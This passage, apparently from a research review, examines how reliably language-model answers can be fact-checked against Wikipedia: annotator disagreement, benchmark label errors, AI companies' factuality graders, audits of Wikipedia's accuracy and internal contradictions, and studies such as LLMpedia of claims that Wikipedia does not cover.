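Min and colleagues also examined 30 claims that the ChatGPT version misjudged, and found that finding the evidence was a much bigger problem than interpreting it. In 70% of the cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way, and in another 17% an irrelevant passage misled the model. It had the right passage and still misjudged the claim in only 3%.

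### Why people disagree

People who read the same encyclopedia can still reach different verdicts. Min and colleagues sorted the claims on which two annotators disagreed by cause:

| Cause | Share of disagreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", but he produced only one music video |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Boseman "became an African American pioneer" |
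| Annotator's mistake | 21% | An annotator missed a fact about the cricketer Jack Leach in a table on another page |
| Likely but not stated | 16% | Leach has "since become" a member of the England team, but the date is unclear |
| Strictness | 11% | A building is called Edmonton's first with LEED certification, but Wikipedia says the first with LEED Gold |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | An ambassador's term starts in 2008 in one place and 2009 in another |
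| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

About 70% of the disagreements were over claims that two careful people could reasonably judge differently. More training for annotators wouldn't resolve these disagreements, and a program that disagrees with one annotator about Boseman hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues similarly reviewed 50 of their students' disagreements and attributed only 24% to annotation errors.

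Professional fact-checkers mostly agree on whether a claim is true, but less often on the exact rating. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compares 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, and finds 749 claims that both had checked. They gave identical ratings to 521 and different ratings to 228, or 30%. Most of the differences came from rating scales, focus or timing. The abstract reports only one conflicting verdict after adjustment for minor differences in rating.

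Poynter (2023) describes a claim about deporting "anyone" involved in voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", whereas PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it "Mostly False". *Fact checking*, an overview of the field, summarises a study by Chloe Lim, who found 77 statements that both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* had checked. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 and close ratings to another 22.

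These figures probably overstate how often professionals would agree on claims in general. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they rarely choose the same ones. The organisation that publishes second can also read the other's article, so their agreement may not be independent.

The difference between a verdict and an exact rating matters when a program is judged against professionals' ratings. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested whether 15 language models could predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Snopes's fact-checkers would presumably also choose a different rating from PolitiFact's fairly often.

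### Experts and harder claims

Research reports are harder to check than biographies. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check machine-written reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Most of these were real sentences from the reports with an error inserted, and the others were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five were false, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 80%. The specialists presumably trusted too many plausible sentences.

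The specialists did much better when they could review a program's verdict and its reasons. After three rounds with increasingly capable programs, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. In 22.4% of the cases that Huang and colleagues analysed, a specialist corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one from the program, and in 2.8%, a wrong answer from the program led a specialist to abandon a right one. Because the researchers knew the answers in advance, these results are evidence of better judgment and not just deference to a program.

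The rest of the benchmark is harder to interpret. SAFE agreed with its final labels on 55.9% of claims and accepted 41% of those labelled as supported, mainly because the evidence was spread across whole papers and SAFE reads only snippets. Huang and colleagues' own checker agreed with 83.4% of the labels. But the specialists had revised the labels after reviewing verdicts from earlier runs of that checker, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to the programs involved, and they plan further expert reviews to correct for this.

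### Mistakes in the answer key

Mislabelled claims can change which checker scores highest. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the checker must decide whether the document supports the statement.

Seo and colleagues ran four language models on all the examples and kept those where at least one model's answer differed from the label and its reasoning passed three automated judges. This left 344 examples for people to inspect. Of these, 117 (6.7% of the full set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was wrong in the other 68. The two people inspecting each example initially agreed only 52.4% of the time.

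Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine models. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. Someone choosing a checker from the original ranking would have preferred MiniCheck to three models that did better on the cleaned set.

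The cleaned set may be slightly unfair to MiniCheck. People inspected only labels that differed from the answer of at least one of four general-purpose language models, so errors that the original annotators and all four models had in common remain. The true number of wrong labels is therefore probably higher than 117. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but kept others from the same companies, including o1.

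### How AI companies check their graders

AI companies now use language models with web access to measure how often their own products get facts wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader that extracts claims from ChatGPT's answers to realistic user requests and uses the web to check them for errors. People independently judged the extracted claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and concluded that it was good enough to use.

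This is the same procedure as in the SAFE study, and it has the same weakness, because nobody seems to have re-examined the claims that the grader and the people agreed on. OpenAI also doesn't report in that passage how many claims the people judged, who those people were or which sources they used. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the 25% disagreement came from bad judgment, ambiguous claims or different evidence.

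It's also unclear how the 75% agreement rate relates to the results. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives an error rate of 4.5% of claims for GPT-5's reasoning model and 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. If people had flagged no more of GPT-5's claims than the grader did, the two could have disagreed on at most 9% of them, even if they never flagged the same claim. The validation sample must have contained many more disputed claims, or the people must have flagged far more errors than the grader, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's account of the disagreements. Either way, the 75% is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy on GPT-5's answers. The gap between the two models is large enough that it may well be real, but the 4.5% shouldn't be read as a precise measurement.

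For another set of tests, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. One copy of o3 listed the claims in each answer, and other copies checked them in batches of ten with a web browser, marking each claim true, false or unsure. GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in these tests. Grader bias towards o3's own answers can't explain this result, because it would have helped o3. OpenAI doesn't mention a human check of the grader in the passage describing these tests.

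In FACTS Grounding, an earlier Google benchmark, three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge whether an answer follows from a document supplied with the question, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. Because the benchmark avoids web search, the evidence is the same for everyone, which removes the problem in the SAFE comparison.

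### When people and programs read the same page

When people and programs use the same evidence, their agreement is a fairer test of how well a program finds and interprets evidence, but it doesn't reveal errors in that evidence. Zhao and colleagues let their students use the whole internet but told them to compare claims with "reliable knowledge sources, such as Wikipedia and Google search results", the same sources that the programs in their study used.

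Min and colleagues found such an error in a Wikipedia article about the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala. The article claimed, citing a news story that didn't support it, that his film *Kick* won him various awards for best debut director. PerplexityAI repeated the claim. The annotator marked it as unsupported, probably because a table in the same article listed only one such award. Without that table, neither an annotator nor a program relying on Wikipedia would have had grounds to reject the claim.

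## Audits of Wikipedia's accuracy and consistency

To find out how often Wikipedia is wrong, researchers have compared it with expert judgment, with the sources it cites, and with itself.

### The comparison with Britannica

In December 2005, the journal Nature published the first comparison of Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to use expert reviewers. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of science articles to specialists without telling them which encyclopedia each article came from. In the 42 usable reviews, the specialists listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept. The worst pair was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev. A historian of science found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article and 8 in Britannica's, some as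 minor as calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its study. Some of the reviewed text came from Britannica's yearbooks or its student encyclopedia. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, so Nature counted material covered in the rest of the article as omitted. Nature also hadn't checked the reviewers' corrections. One reviewer thought the Italian town of Crotone should be "Crotona", and Nature recorded Britannica's correct spelling as an error.

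Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that its staff had taken excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that reviewers who didn't know which was which had no reason to be harsher on one. It also pointed out that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but not of the error counts. If reviewers' mistakes inflated both totals in proportion, Wikipedia would still look about a third worse than Britannica, but both would have fewer errors than Nature reported. For someone who uses Wikipedia as a standard of truth, the number of errors matters more than how it compares with Britannica's. The count also can't be converted into an error rate per claim, because Nature counted the errors in each article but not the claims.

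### Verifiable, but not necessarily true

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check each statement against a reliable published source, but editors don't promise that every statement is true. They can't add something that no such source has published, even if they are sure it's true. An earlier version of the policy called this standard "verifiability, not truth". MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* criticised the standard on the grounds that objective truth "isn't all that important" to Wikipedia.

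The rule makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, since editors can't assess what a stranger claims to know but can look up a source. It also lets published mistakes persist. If Ilse Varnholt's article had the wrong year because a published history of Aarhus University did, an editor who had seen the university's private staff records couldn't use them to correct the date.

The same policy forbids editors from citing Wikipedia, or publications that rely on it, as a source. They must find the source the article cites, confirm that it supports the statement, and use it directly. FActScore uses the article itself as the evidence, without this check. Whether this matters depends on how often the cited sources support what the articles say.

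### Do the cited sources support the text?

Many statements on Wikipedia have no citation. The policy requires one only for quotations, contentious claims about living or recently dead people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Editors can mark a statement with a "citation needed" tag. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles had at least one such tag in September 2025. That figure excludes articles whose missing citations no editor has tagged, and many of the tagged statements may be true.

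A citation can also fail to support the sentence it follows, as with the awards in Sajid Nadiadwala's article. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a program built to find such citations. SIDE searches a collection of 134 million web pages for other pages that might support the text before a citation. A second model, trained on existing Wikipedia citations, then scores the cited source and the alternatives. If an alternative scores higher, SIDE suggests it as a replacement. At a strict setting, SIDE flagged only 15% of the citations that editors had tagged as failing, but about 90% of the citations it flagged had been tagged. The rest of the flagged citations came from "featured" articles, which editors have chosen for their quality.

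Petroni and colleagues also write that the reference contained no evidence for the claim more than 40% of the time. This rate applies to citations that SIDE and then crowd workers had already flagged as suspicious, not to all of Wikipedia. The researchers started with 2,016 claims for which SIDE ranked another source above the one cited, and asked crowd workers to read a passage from each cited page. They then re-examined more than 100 citations in which the workers had found no evidence. Of these, 41.3% had none, 18.2% supported part of the claim, and 30.2% supported it fully, often in passages that the workers hadn't seen. For the rest, the evidence was behind a paywall or in material such as video.

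Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, provide something closer to a general rate, though only for biographies. They studied 1,485 articles, including those on all the people in FActScore's tests. The lead, the summary that opens a Wikipedia article, often has no citations because it is supposed to repeat what the body says. They therefore compared claims in the lead with the body, and cited claims in the body with their freely accessible online sources. The body didn't support 19.3% of the lead claims, and these sources didn't support 26.5% of the body claims.

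These claims may still be true. Many lead sections give a date or place of birth that doesn't appear elsewhere in the article. Articles also often rely on books and paywalled newspapers, which Walden and colleagues left out because they couldn't check them at scale. An accurate claim taken from a book could therefore count as unsupported if the sentence also cited a web page that didn't mention it.

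A language model, GPT-4o-mini, made these judgments, so they are subject to the same errors as any other automated fact-checker's verdicts. On a trial set of 160 claims, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. As a hypothetical example, if the model recognised 90% of supported claims and wrongly accepted 5% of unsupported ones, correcting for these errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula would lower the unsupported share from 26.5% to about 19%. The model's misreadings could therefore account for a good part of the result.

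Missing citations are a bigger obstacle to tracing a claim. Walden and colleagues couldn't trace 82% of lead claims to an outside source, mostly because the relevant sentences in the body had no citation of their own. Editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so some of these sentences probably do have a source, but a program that matches each sentence with its own footnote wouldn't find it.

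### Contradictions between pages

Comparing Wikipedia's pages with one another can also reveal errors without an outside source. If two pages give different years for the same event, at least one is wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how many of Wikipedia's facts contradict other facts in it.

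They define a fact as inconsistent with a collection of documents if evidence within the collection refutes it. The evidence may have to come from more than one page. For example, Wikipedia's article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. Another article locates the oldest deciphered sentence on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century BC. The second and third articles refute the first only when combined.

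A single contradiction is enough to show that a fact is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent would require searching the whole encyclopedia. Semnani and colleagues found that people are good at judging contradictions but slow to find them, so the researchers built CLAIRE, a language-model agent that searches for them. CLAIRE receives a fact and the paragraph it came from. In each of up to ten steps, it can search Wikipedia, look up how similarly named people or things differ, or request an explanation of a technical term. Each search returns 15 passages. CLAIRE then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that something in Wikipedia contradicts it, and people check the facts it flags.

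People need to check apparent contradictions because many are harmless. For example, Wikipedia gives both 1805 and 1859 as birth years for a Jonathan Browning, but these belong to a father and son with the same name. One page converts the five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money and another to $1.70, probably because the first rounds the figure. In a trial with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, CLAIRE helped them find 64.7% more contradictions in the same amount of time, but one editor complained about how often it was wrong.

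### The Duke of Châtellerault

Semnani and colleagues give an example of a real contradiction from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also takes evidence from Wikipedia's tables. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, when the title was created. Wikipedia contains evidence for the 1515 date, but its table of the dukes of Châtellerault wrongly dates the title's creation to 1492.

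Suppose that one chatbot says the title dates from 1515 and another says 1492. The verdicts depend on what the checker retrieves:

| Evidence retrieved | "Created in 1515" (true) | "Created in 1492" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The passage with 1515 | Supported | Refuted |
| The table with 1492 | Refuted | Supported |
| Both | Depends on the checker | Depends on the checker |

If a checker stops at the first relevant passage, its accuracy depends on which of the two the search ranks higher. If it finds only the table, it rejects a true claim and passes a false one, which are both kinds of error from the score formula. FActScore has no rule for the last row because it assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict, for conflicting evidence, would at least alert the reader to the contradiction.

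### How many facts contradict another page

Semnani and colleagues randomly sampled 700 facts from a 1 November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, the interval corresponds to 37.6 million to 121.9 million contradictory facts.

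Semnani and colleagues describe 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the 656 facts it didn't flag. It can't detect an article that contradicts itself, because it searches only pages other than the one the fact came from. It also performed only moderately well on WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that they labelled by hand. Given one contradicted and one uncontradicted fact from WikiCollide, it would score the contradicted one higher about 75% of the time. These facts were probably harder to judge than most, because a simpler program had selected them as suspicious.

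Still, "at least 3.3%" is a little too strong. Because the sample was small, the share of all Wikipedia facts that CLAIRE and the human reviewers would find inconsistent could be as low as 1.6%, which is a safer minimum.

The 3.3% figure measures inconsistency, and the true error rate could be lower or higher. Both the correct date of 1515 and the wrong date of 1492 count as inconsistent. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, only about half of the 3.3% would be wrong. Sometimes neither statement has to be wrong, since 10.6% of the contradictions in WikiCollide come from different definitions or interpretations of a term. On the other hand, the figure leaves out every error that no other page contradicts.

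Semnani and colleagues also used WikiCollide to find the most common kinds of contradictions. They drew its facts from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. People confirmed contradictions for 331 of the 955 facts (34.7%), but because of the earlier filtering, this share does not measure how common contradictions are in Wikipedia. Of the 331, 54.7% involve numbers. For example, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him about 34. In 23.0% of all the contradictions, the numbers differ by exactly one, often in a date. Another 17.5% are logical contradictions, such as a statement on one page that negates a statement on another.

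Small differences in dates matter for a fact-checker because chatbot biographies usually contain several dates, and a one-year difference is enough to change a verdict from "supported" to "refuted".

Contradictions also affect the benchmarks for testing fact-checkers. Using the same method, Semnani and colleagues found that other evidence in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS. A checker that retrieved the contradicting page would lose marks for returning "refuted", even if that page was correct. They found the same problem in 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, where each question is supposed to have only one right answer. Differences of a few points between checkers on these benchmarks could therefore reflect which pages each checker happened to retrieve.

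### Are history articles less reliable?

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by topic. History has the highest, at 17.7%, followed by everyday life at 16.9% and society and social sciences at 14.3%. The rate is 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. They conclude that Wikipedia is less reliable on subjects that depend on narrative than on technical ones.

All five topic rates are well above the overall 3.3%. Since the overall rate is a weighted average across topics, these five could be rates of confirmed contradictions in the same sample only if other topics fall well below 3.3%. The paper's appendix describes the topic rates as the distribution of "potentially inconsistent claims", which suggests that they include every fact CLAIRE flagged, whether or not people confirmed it. The comparable overall figure would then be 44 out of 700, or 6.3%. Since people rejected 21 of those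 44 flags, the rate of real contradictions in history articles is probably much lower than 17.7%.

The order of the topics is uncertain too. If the rates come from the 700 sampled facts, as the paper says, the 44 flags are spread over all the topics, and a few more or fewer in one topic could change its rank. CLAIRE might also raise more false alarms in history, where scholars often disagree about dates and causes.

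Even a reliable ranking of topics by number of contradictions might not reflect their accuracy. History could have more contradictions than mathematics simply because its articles overlap more. The date of a battle can appear in articles on the war, the generals, the town and the year, while a detail of a mathematical proof may appear in only one article.

### Errors that no other page contradicts

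A search for contradictions can't find a mistake that appears in every relevant Wikipedia article. If the articles on Varnholt, Aarhus University and Danish botany all take the year 1948 from the same book, CLAIRE will find no contradiction. An editor who notices that two pages disagree can also change the correct page to match the wrong one, which makes Wikipedia more consistent but less accurate.

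The method also tends to miss errors about obscure subjects. If only one page mentions a subject, no other page can contradict it, and subjects that Wikipedia leaves out never enter the sample.

A well-made hoax is an extreme case because other pages have no real facts to report about an invented person. Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied hoax articles in *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), before chatbots made convincing articles easy to produce. They found that editors catch most hoaxes quickly, but a few survive for a long time and attract links from other websites. Their data included only hoaxes that editors had eventually discovered, so the share that survives is probably higher than they could measure.

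False statements about real people can also escape detection. Shortly before Nature's comparison in 2005, the journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his Wikipedia biography falsely linked him to the assassination of Robert Kennedy, for whom he had once worked. A program that searched for contradictions would have caught this only if another page had contradicted it.

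## Studies of claims the sources do not cover

To find out how much Wikipedia leaves out, researchers look elsewhere for evidence on claims that a checker couldn't confirm, or they ask chatbots about subjects that may have no Wikipedia article. They need these methods because an audit of what Wikipedia says can't show how much is missing.

### Thirty unsupported claims

Min and colleagues worried that FActScore might penalise a chatbot for true claims about little-known people. They took 30 random claims that ChatGPT had made about people in their two rarest categories and that annotators had marked as unsupported, then searched the whole web for evidence. They found evidence for three, including the claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which they confirmed from Google Books. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information they could find elsewhere.

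Three of the 30 claims were true, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27% for the share of all such claims that are true. Min and colleagues also chose only people who had a Wikipedia page.

The 10% figure is the share of unsupported claims that are true, while coverage is the share of true claims that Wikipedia supports, so even an exact 10% wouldn't establish that coverage is high. For the rarest people, only about 16% of ChatGPT's claims had support. Out of 100 claims about them, 84 would be unsupported, and if a tenth of those were true, Wikipedia would be missing about 8 of 24 true claims, which puts its coverage at about two thirds. Coverage would be about 90% at the low end of the interval and 42% at the high end. The sample also included somewhat better-known people, for whom more of ChatGPT's claims had support, so coverage for the whole group is probably higher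 than these estimates.

In 2023 ChatGPT made many mistakes about obscure people, which is partly why few of the unsupported claims were true. If a more accurate model were checked against the same Wikipedia, a larger share of its unsupported claims would be true.

### What chatbot users ask about

FActScore's subjects all have Wikipedia pages, but many of the things people ask chatbots about don't. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took names from WildChat, a collection of one million real chatbot conversations. The researchers used language models to find proper nouns in the English messages and remove ambiguous ones, then saved whatever they could read of Google's top ten results for each name. This left 7,917 people, companies, products, places and other subjects, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among the saved results.

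The paper treats these subjects as having no Wikipedia page. This may slightly overestimate how many lack one, since a page could exist without reaching Google's top ten results. But the researchers also dropped every name for which they had no usable web page, so the benchmark excludes the most obscure subjects.

They asked 15 models for a paragraph on each subject and checked the answers against the saved pages with FActScore's method. In one comparison, all eight models tested, including two that could search the web, did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Their answers on such subjects probably are less accurate. But the comparison counts an answer as correct only if the checker finds support for every claim in it, which magnifies small differences in coverage. GPT-4o's answers contained about 27 claims on average. An answer with 27 true claims would pass 76% of the time if the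 checker had a 99% chance of confirming each one independently, but only 44% of the time if that chance were 97%.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed every claim the checker had marked as unsupported in three models' answers about 50 subjects, and found that between 19% and 27% weren't mistakes by the model. Sometimes the search had missed the relevant passage, and sometimes the checker had misread it. The rates were similar for the three models, so these checking errors probably don't affect the ranking much. The review didn't compare subjects with and without Wikipedia pages, so the errors could still explain part of the gap between those two groups.

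### An encyclopedia written from memory

The largest study of uncovered claims is *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), in which three language models wrote encyclopedias without looking anything up. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked the names in it that might deserve their own articles. A program removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer". The model then wrote an article on each remaining name, marked more names, and repeated the process until it had produced about a million articles. Models from DeepSeek and Meta wrote about 120,000 each from the same starting point. With some smaller runs, the total came to about 1.3 million.

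Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, took up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. It was instructed never to treat a claim's absence from the page as refutation. If it returned "refuted" but explained that the page didn't mention the point, a filter changed the verdict to "insufficient". *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper about the project's website, reports 20,092 audited claims about 2,010 subjects.

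In a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5 mini's articles, only 567 subjects (56.7%) had a Wikipedia page. For those 567, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. The supported share falls steadily with distance from Bush, measured in links:

| Links from Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient | "Not supported" in a two-way verdict |
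|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 44.0% |

The share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support rises from 6% to 44% with distance, but almost the whole increase is in claims that it doesn't settle. It contradicts no more than 2% of the claims at any distance. A checker with only two verdicts would report just the rise in unsupported claims, and someone who took "not supported" to mean "false" would conclude that the model makes seven times as many errors about distant subjects as about close ones. The first row comes from only ten articles, so the apparent fall in refuted claims from 2.0% to 1.0% means little.

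The percentages in the table exclude subjects without a Wikipedia page. If a checker limited to Wikipedia marked every claim about those subjects as unsupported, the supported share for the random sample would drop from 68.4% to about 39%.

Some of the "insufficient" claims may appear elsewhere in Wikipedia, because GPT-4.1 nano was given only the subject's own article. Min and colleagues found a similar case, in which Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* mentions the writer Zamfir Arbore's work for it, but the article on Arbore does not.

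One person reviewed only 99 of the verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" and 31 of the "insufficient". Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the person's own totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. But the person can't have agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts while giving only 24. Errors that cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict also may not cancel out in the full audit, where only about one verdict in eighty is "refuted". If 4 in 33 "supported" verdicts are wrong across the full audit, the supported share drops from 68.4% to about 60%. Correcting the mistaken "insufficient" verdicts would add back two percentage points at most.

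### What the "precision" column leaves out

Saeed and Razniewski also report a precision that stays between 96.5% and 98.7% from one link to six. They divide the number of supported claims by the number of supported and refuted claims, whereas factual precision divides by all claims. At six links, their measure excludes the 43% of the model's claims that were neither supported nor refuted, so it would be equally high whether those claims were all true or all invented.

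Averaging by article also affects the reported precision. At six links, the supported and refuted shares in the table give 56.0/57.0, or 98.2%, but the paper reports 96.5% because it calculates precision for each article and then averages the results. Suppose one article has ten supported claims, and another has one supported, one refuted and eight insufficient. Their precisions are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, although 11 of the 12 settled claims (92%) are supported. An article with a few settled claims therefore counts as much as an article with ten. Precision is undefined for an article with no settled claims, since the formula divides zero by zero.

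### Subjects that Wikipedia leaves out

For the 433 subjects in the random sample that had no Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski searched a "curated web" of approved sites. They scored 133 domains, including other encyclopedias, government sites, newspapers, journals and universities, and read up to three pages per subject. They found usable evidence for 311 subjects. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and was insufficient for 41.8%.

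The search returned nothing usable for the other 122 subjects, or 28.2%. Counting their claims as unsupported would lower the supported share for all 433 subjects to about 41%. Some of the 122 may be well documented in books, behind paywalls or on sites that the scoring rules exclude. Unlisted sites ending in .edu, .gov or .org qualify automatically, but most other unlisted sites score 35 out of 100, below the required 60. A page about Ilse Varnholt on a Danish university's .dk site wouldn't qualify unless the university was on the list.

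Other subjects among the 122 may not exist. In their second paper, Saeed and Razniewski warn that the model can invent a subject and write a whole article about it.

The same model's score can also change substantially with the source used to check it. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5 mini's claims, while the approved sites supported 76.3%. GPT-5 mini's lead over Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, was 6.9 points when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points when checked against the approved sites.

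### Unrecorded truth or undetected invention

An "insufficient" claim could be a true detail missing from the pages searched or a plausible invention. Saeed and Razniewski mostly favour the first explanation in their methods paper, arguing that the model doesn't make more false claims about distant subjects and that the evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge. The abstract of the second paper is more cautious: "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell".

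The caution is justified because, even if all the verdicts are right, the share of true claims six links from Bush could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. The same uncertainty affects their comparison with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which leading models score above 90%. They describe GPT-5 mini's 68.4% as more than 21 points lower than its MMLU result. But if all the claims with insufficient evidence were true, nearly 99% of the model's claims would be true, which is above its MMLU score.

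The low refuted rate isn't strong evidence against invention, because a page can refute a false claim only if it covers the same point. For example, the article on Varnholt could refute a wrong year but not an invented medal. At six links, a refuted rate of 1% would mean that 2% of the model's claims are false if Wikipedia contradicts half of the false ones, or 20% if it contradicts only one in twenty.

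Some of the claims labeled insufficient are true. Wikipedia supported four claims in GPT-5 mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and had insufficient evidence for six. The approved sites supported five of those six.

A related project offers broader evidence that models contain information about many things that reference works leave out. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, had a larger model, GPT-5.1, list facts from memory, each as a subject, relation and object. The result contained 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million things. In a sample of 1,000 of those things, 36.8% weren't in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. People who searched the web for the missing ones confirmed that 90.5% existed, judged 4.9% plausible and found no evidence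 for 4.6%. In a separate sample of 200 facts, they judged 94.5% true.

These results make it less likely that most of LLMpedia's obscure subjects are inventions. They are weaker evidence about the claims in its articles, because a model can invent details about a real person. GPT-5 mini also seems less reliable than GPT-5.1. When Hu and colleagues compared models before the main run, they judged 83.5% of GPT-5.1's facts to be true and 70.5% of GPT-5 mini's. The judges in that trial had no descriptions of the subjects, which may have lowered both figures.

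Two results in the LLMpedia methods paper suggest that the models invented some of the insufficient claims. When all three models wrote about the same 1,000 subjects, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5 mini's claims and 79.1% of those from Meta's Llama. The Wikipedia pages were the same, so gaps in them can't explain the difference unless Llama included more obscure details. Llama's precision was also lower, at 95.2% compared with 98.5% for GPT-5 mini, so it probably made more mistakes.

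Saeed and Razniewski also tried eight ways of prompting GPT-5 mini and checked 500 articles from each. Settings that produced more refuted claims generally also produced more insufficient ones. The rates ranged from 3.4% refuted and 2.9% insufficient in the best case to 8.2% and 7.3% in the worst. If the insufficient claims were all true but unrecorded, there would be no obvious reason for the two rates to rise together. They attribute the higher error rates when the model reasoned for longer to speculative detail.

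To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to repeat Min and colleagues' check on a larger scale. They could draw a random sample of insufficient claims and look for evidence on the web, in archives and printed books, and from specialists. About 400 claims would be enough to estimate the true share to within five percentage points if the searchers could settle all of them, but any unsettled claims would widen that range. The searchers would also have to be careful with web pages, because AI-generated text is concentrated on sites that few others link to, where obscure subjects are likely to appear.

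An easier test is to alter true claims about obscure subjects and count how often the source refutes the altered versions. This would show how strongly a refuted rate of 1% suggests that few claims are false. The test would probably overstate how well the source catches errors, since the original claims would have to be ones that someone has documented.

### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence is in English. Min and colleagues chose people from four world regions but checked the claims about them against English Wikipedia, and WildHallucinations uses only English conversations. Neither study can show how well a checker would work with Wikipedia in another language.

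The LLMpedia methods paper reports smaller runs on set topics that hint at the problem. On the US civil rights movement, 83.0% of the subjects in the DeepSeek model's encyclopedia had a Wikipedia page, and 17.4% of its claims about those subjects were insufficient. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, 70.3% had a page and 24.8% of the claims were insufficient. Precision fell only slightly, from 96.9% to 95.9%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the rise in insufficient claims to weaker Wikipedia coverage of a subject outside the English-speaking world. That is plausible, but the model may also have known less about the subject. Checking the same claims against Dutch and Indonesian sources would help to show which explanation is right.

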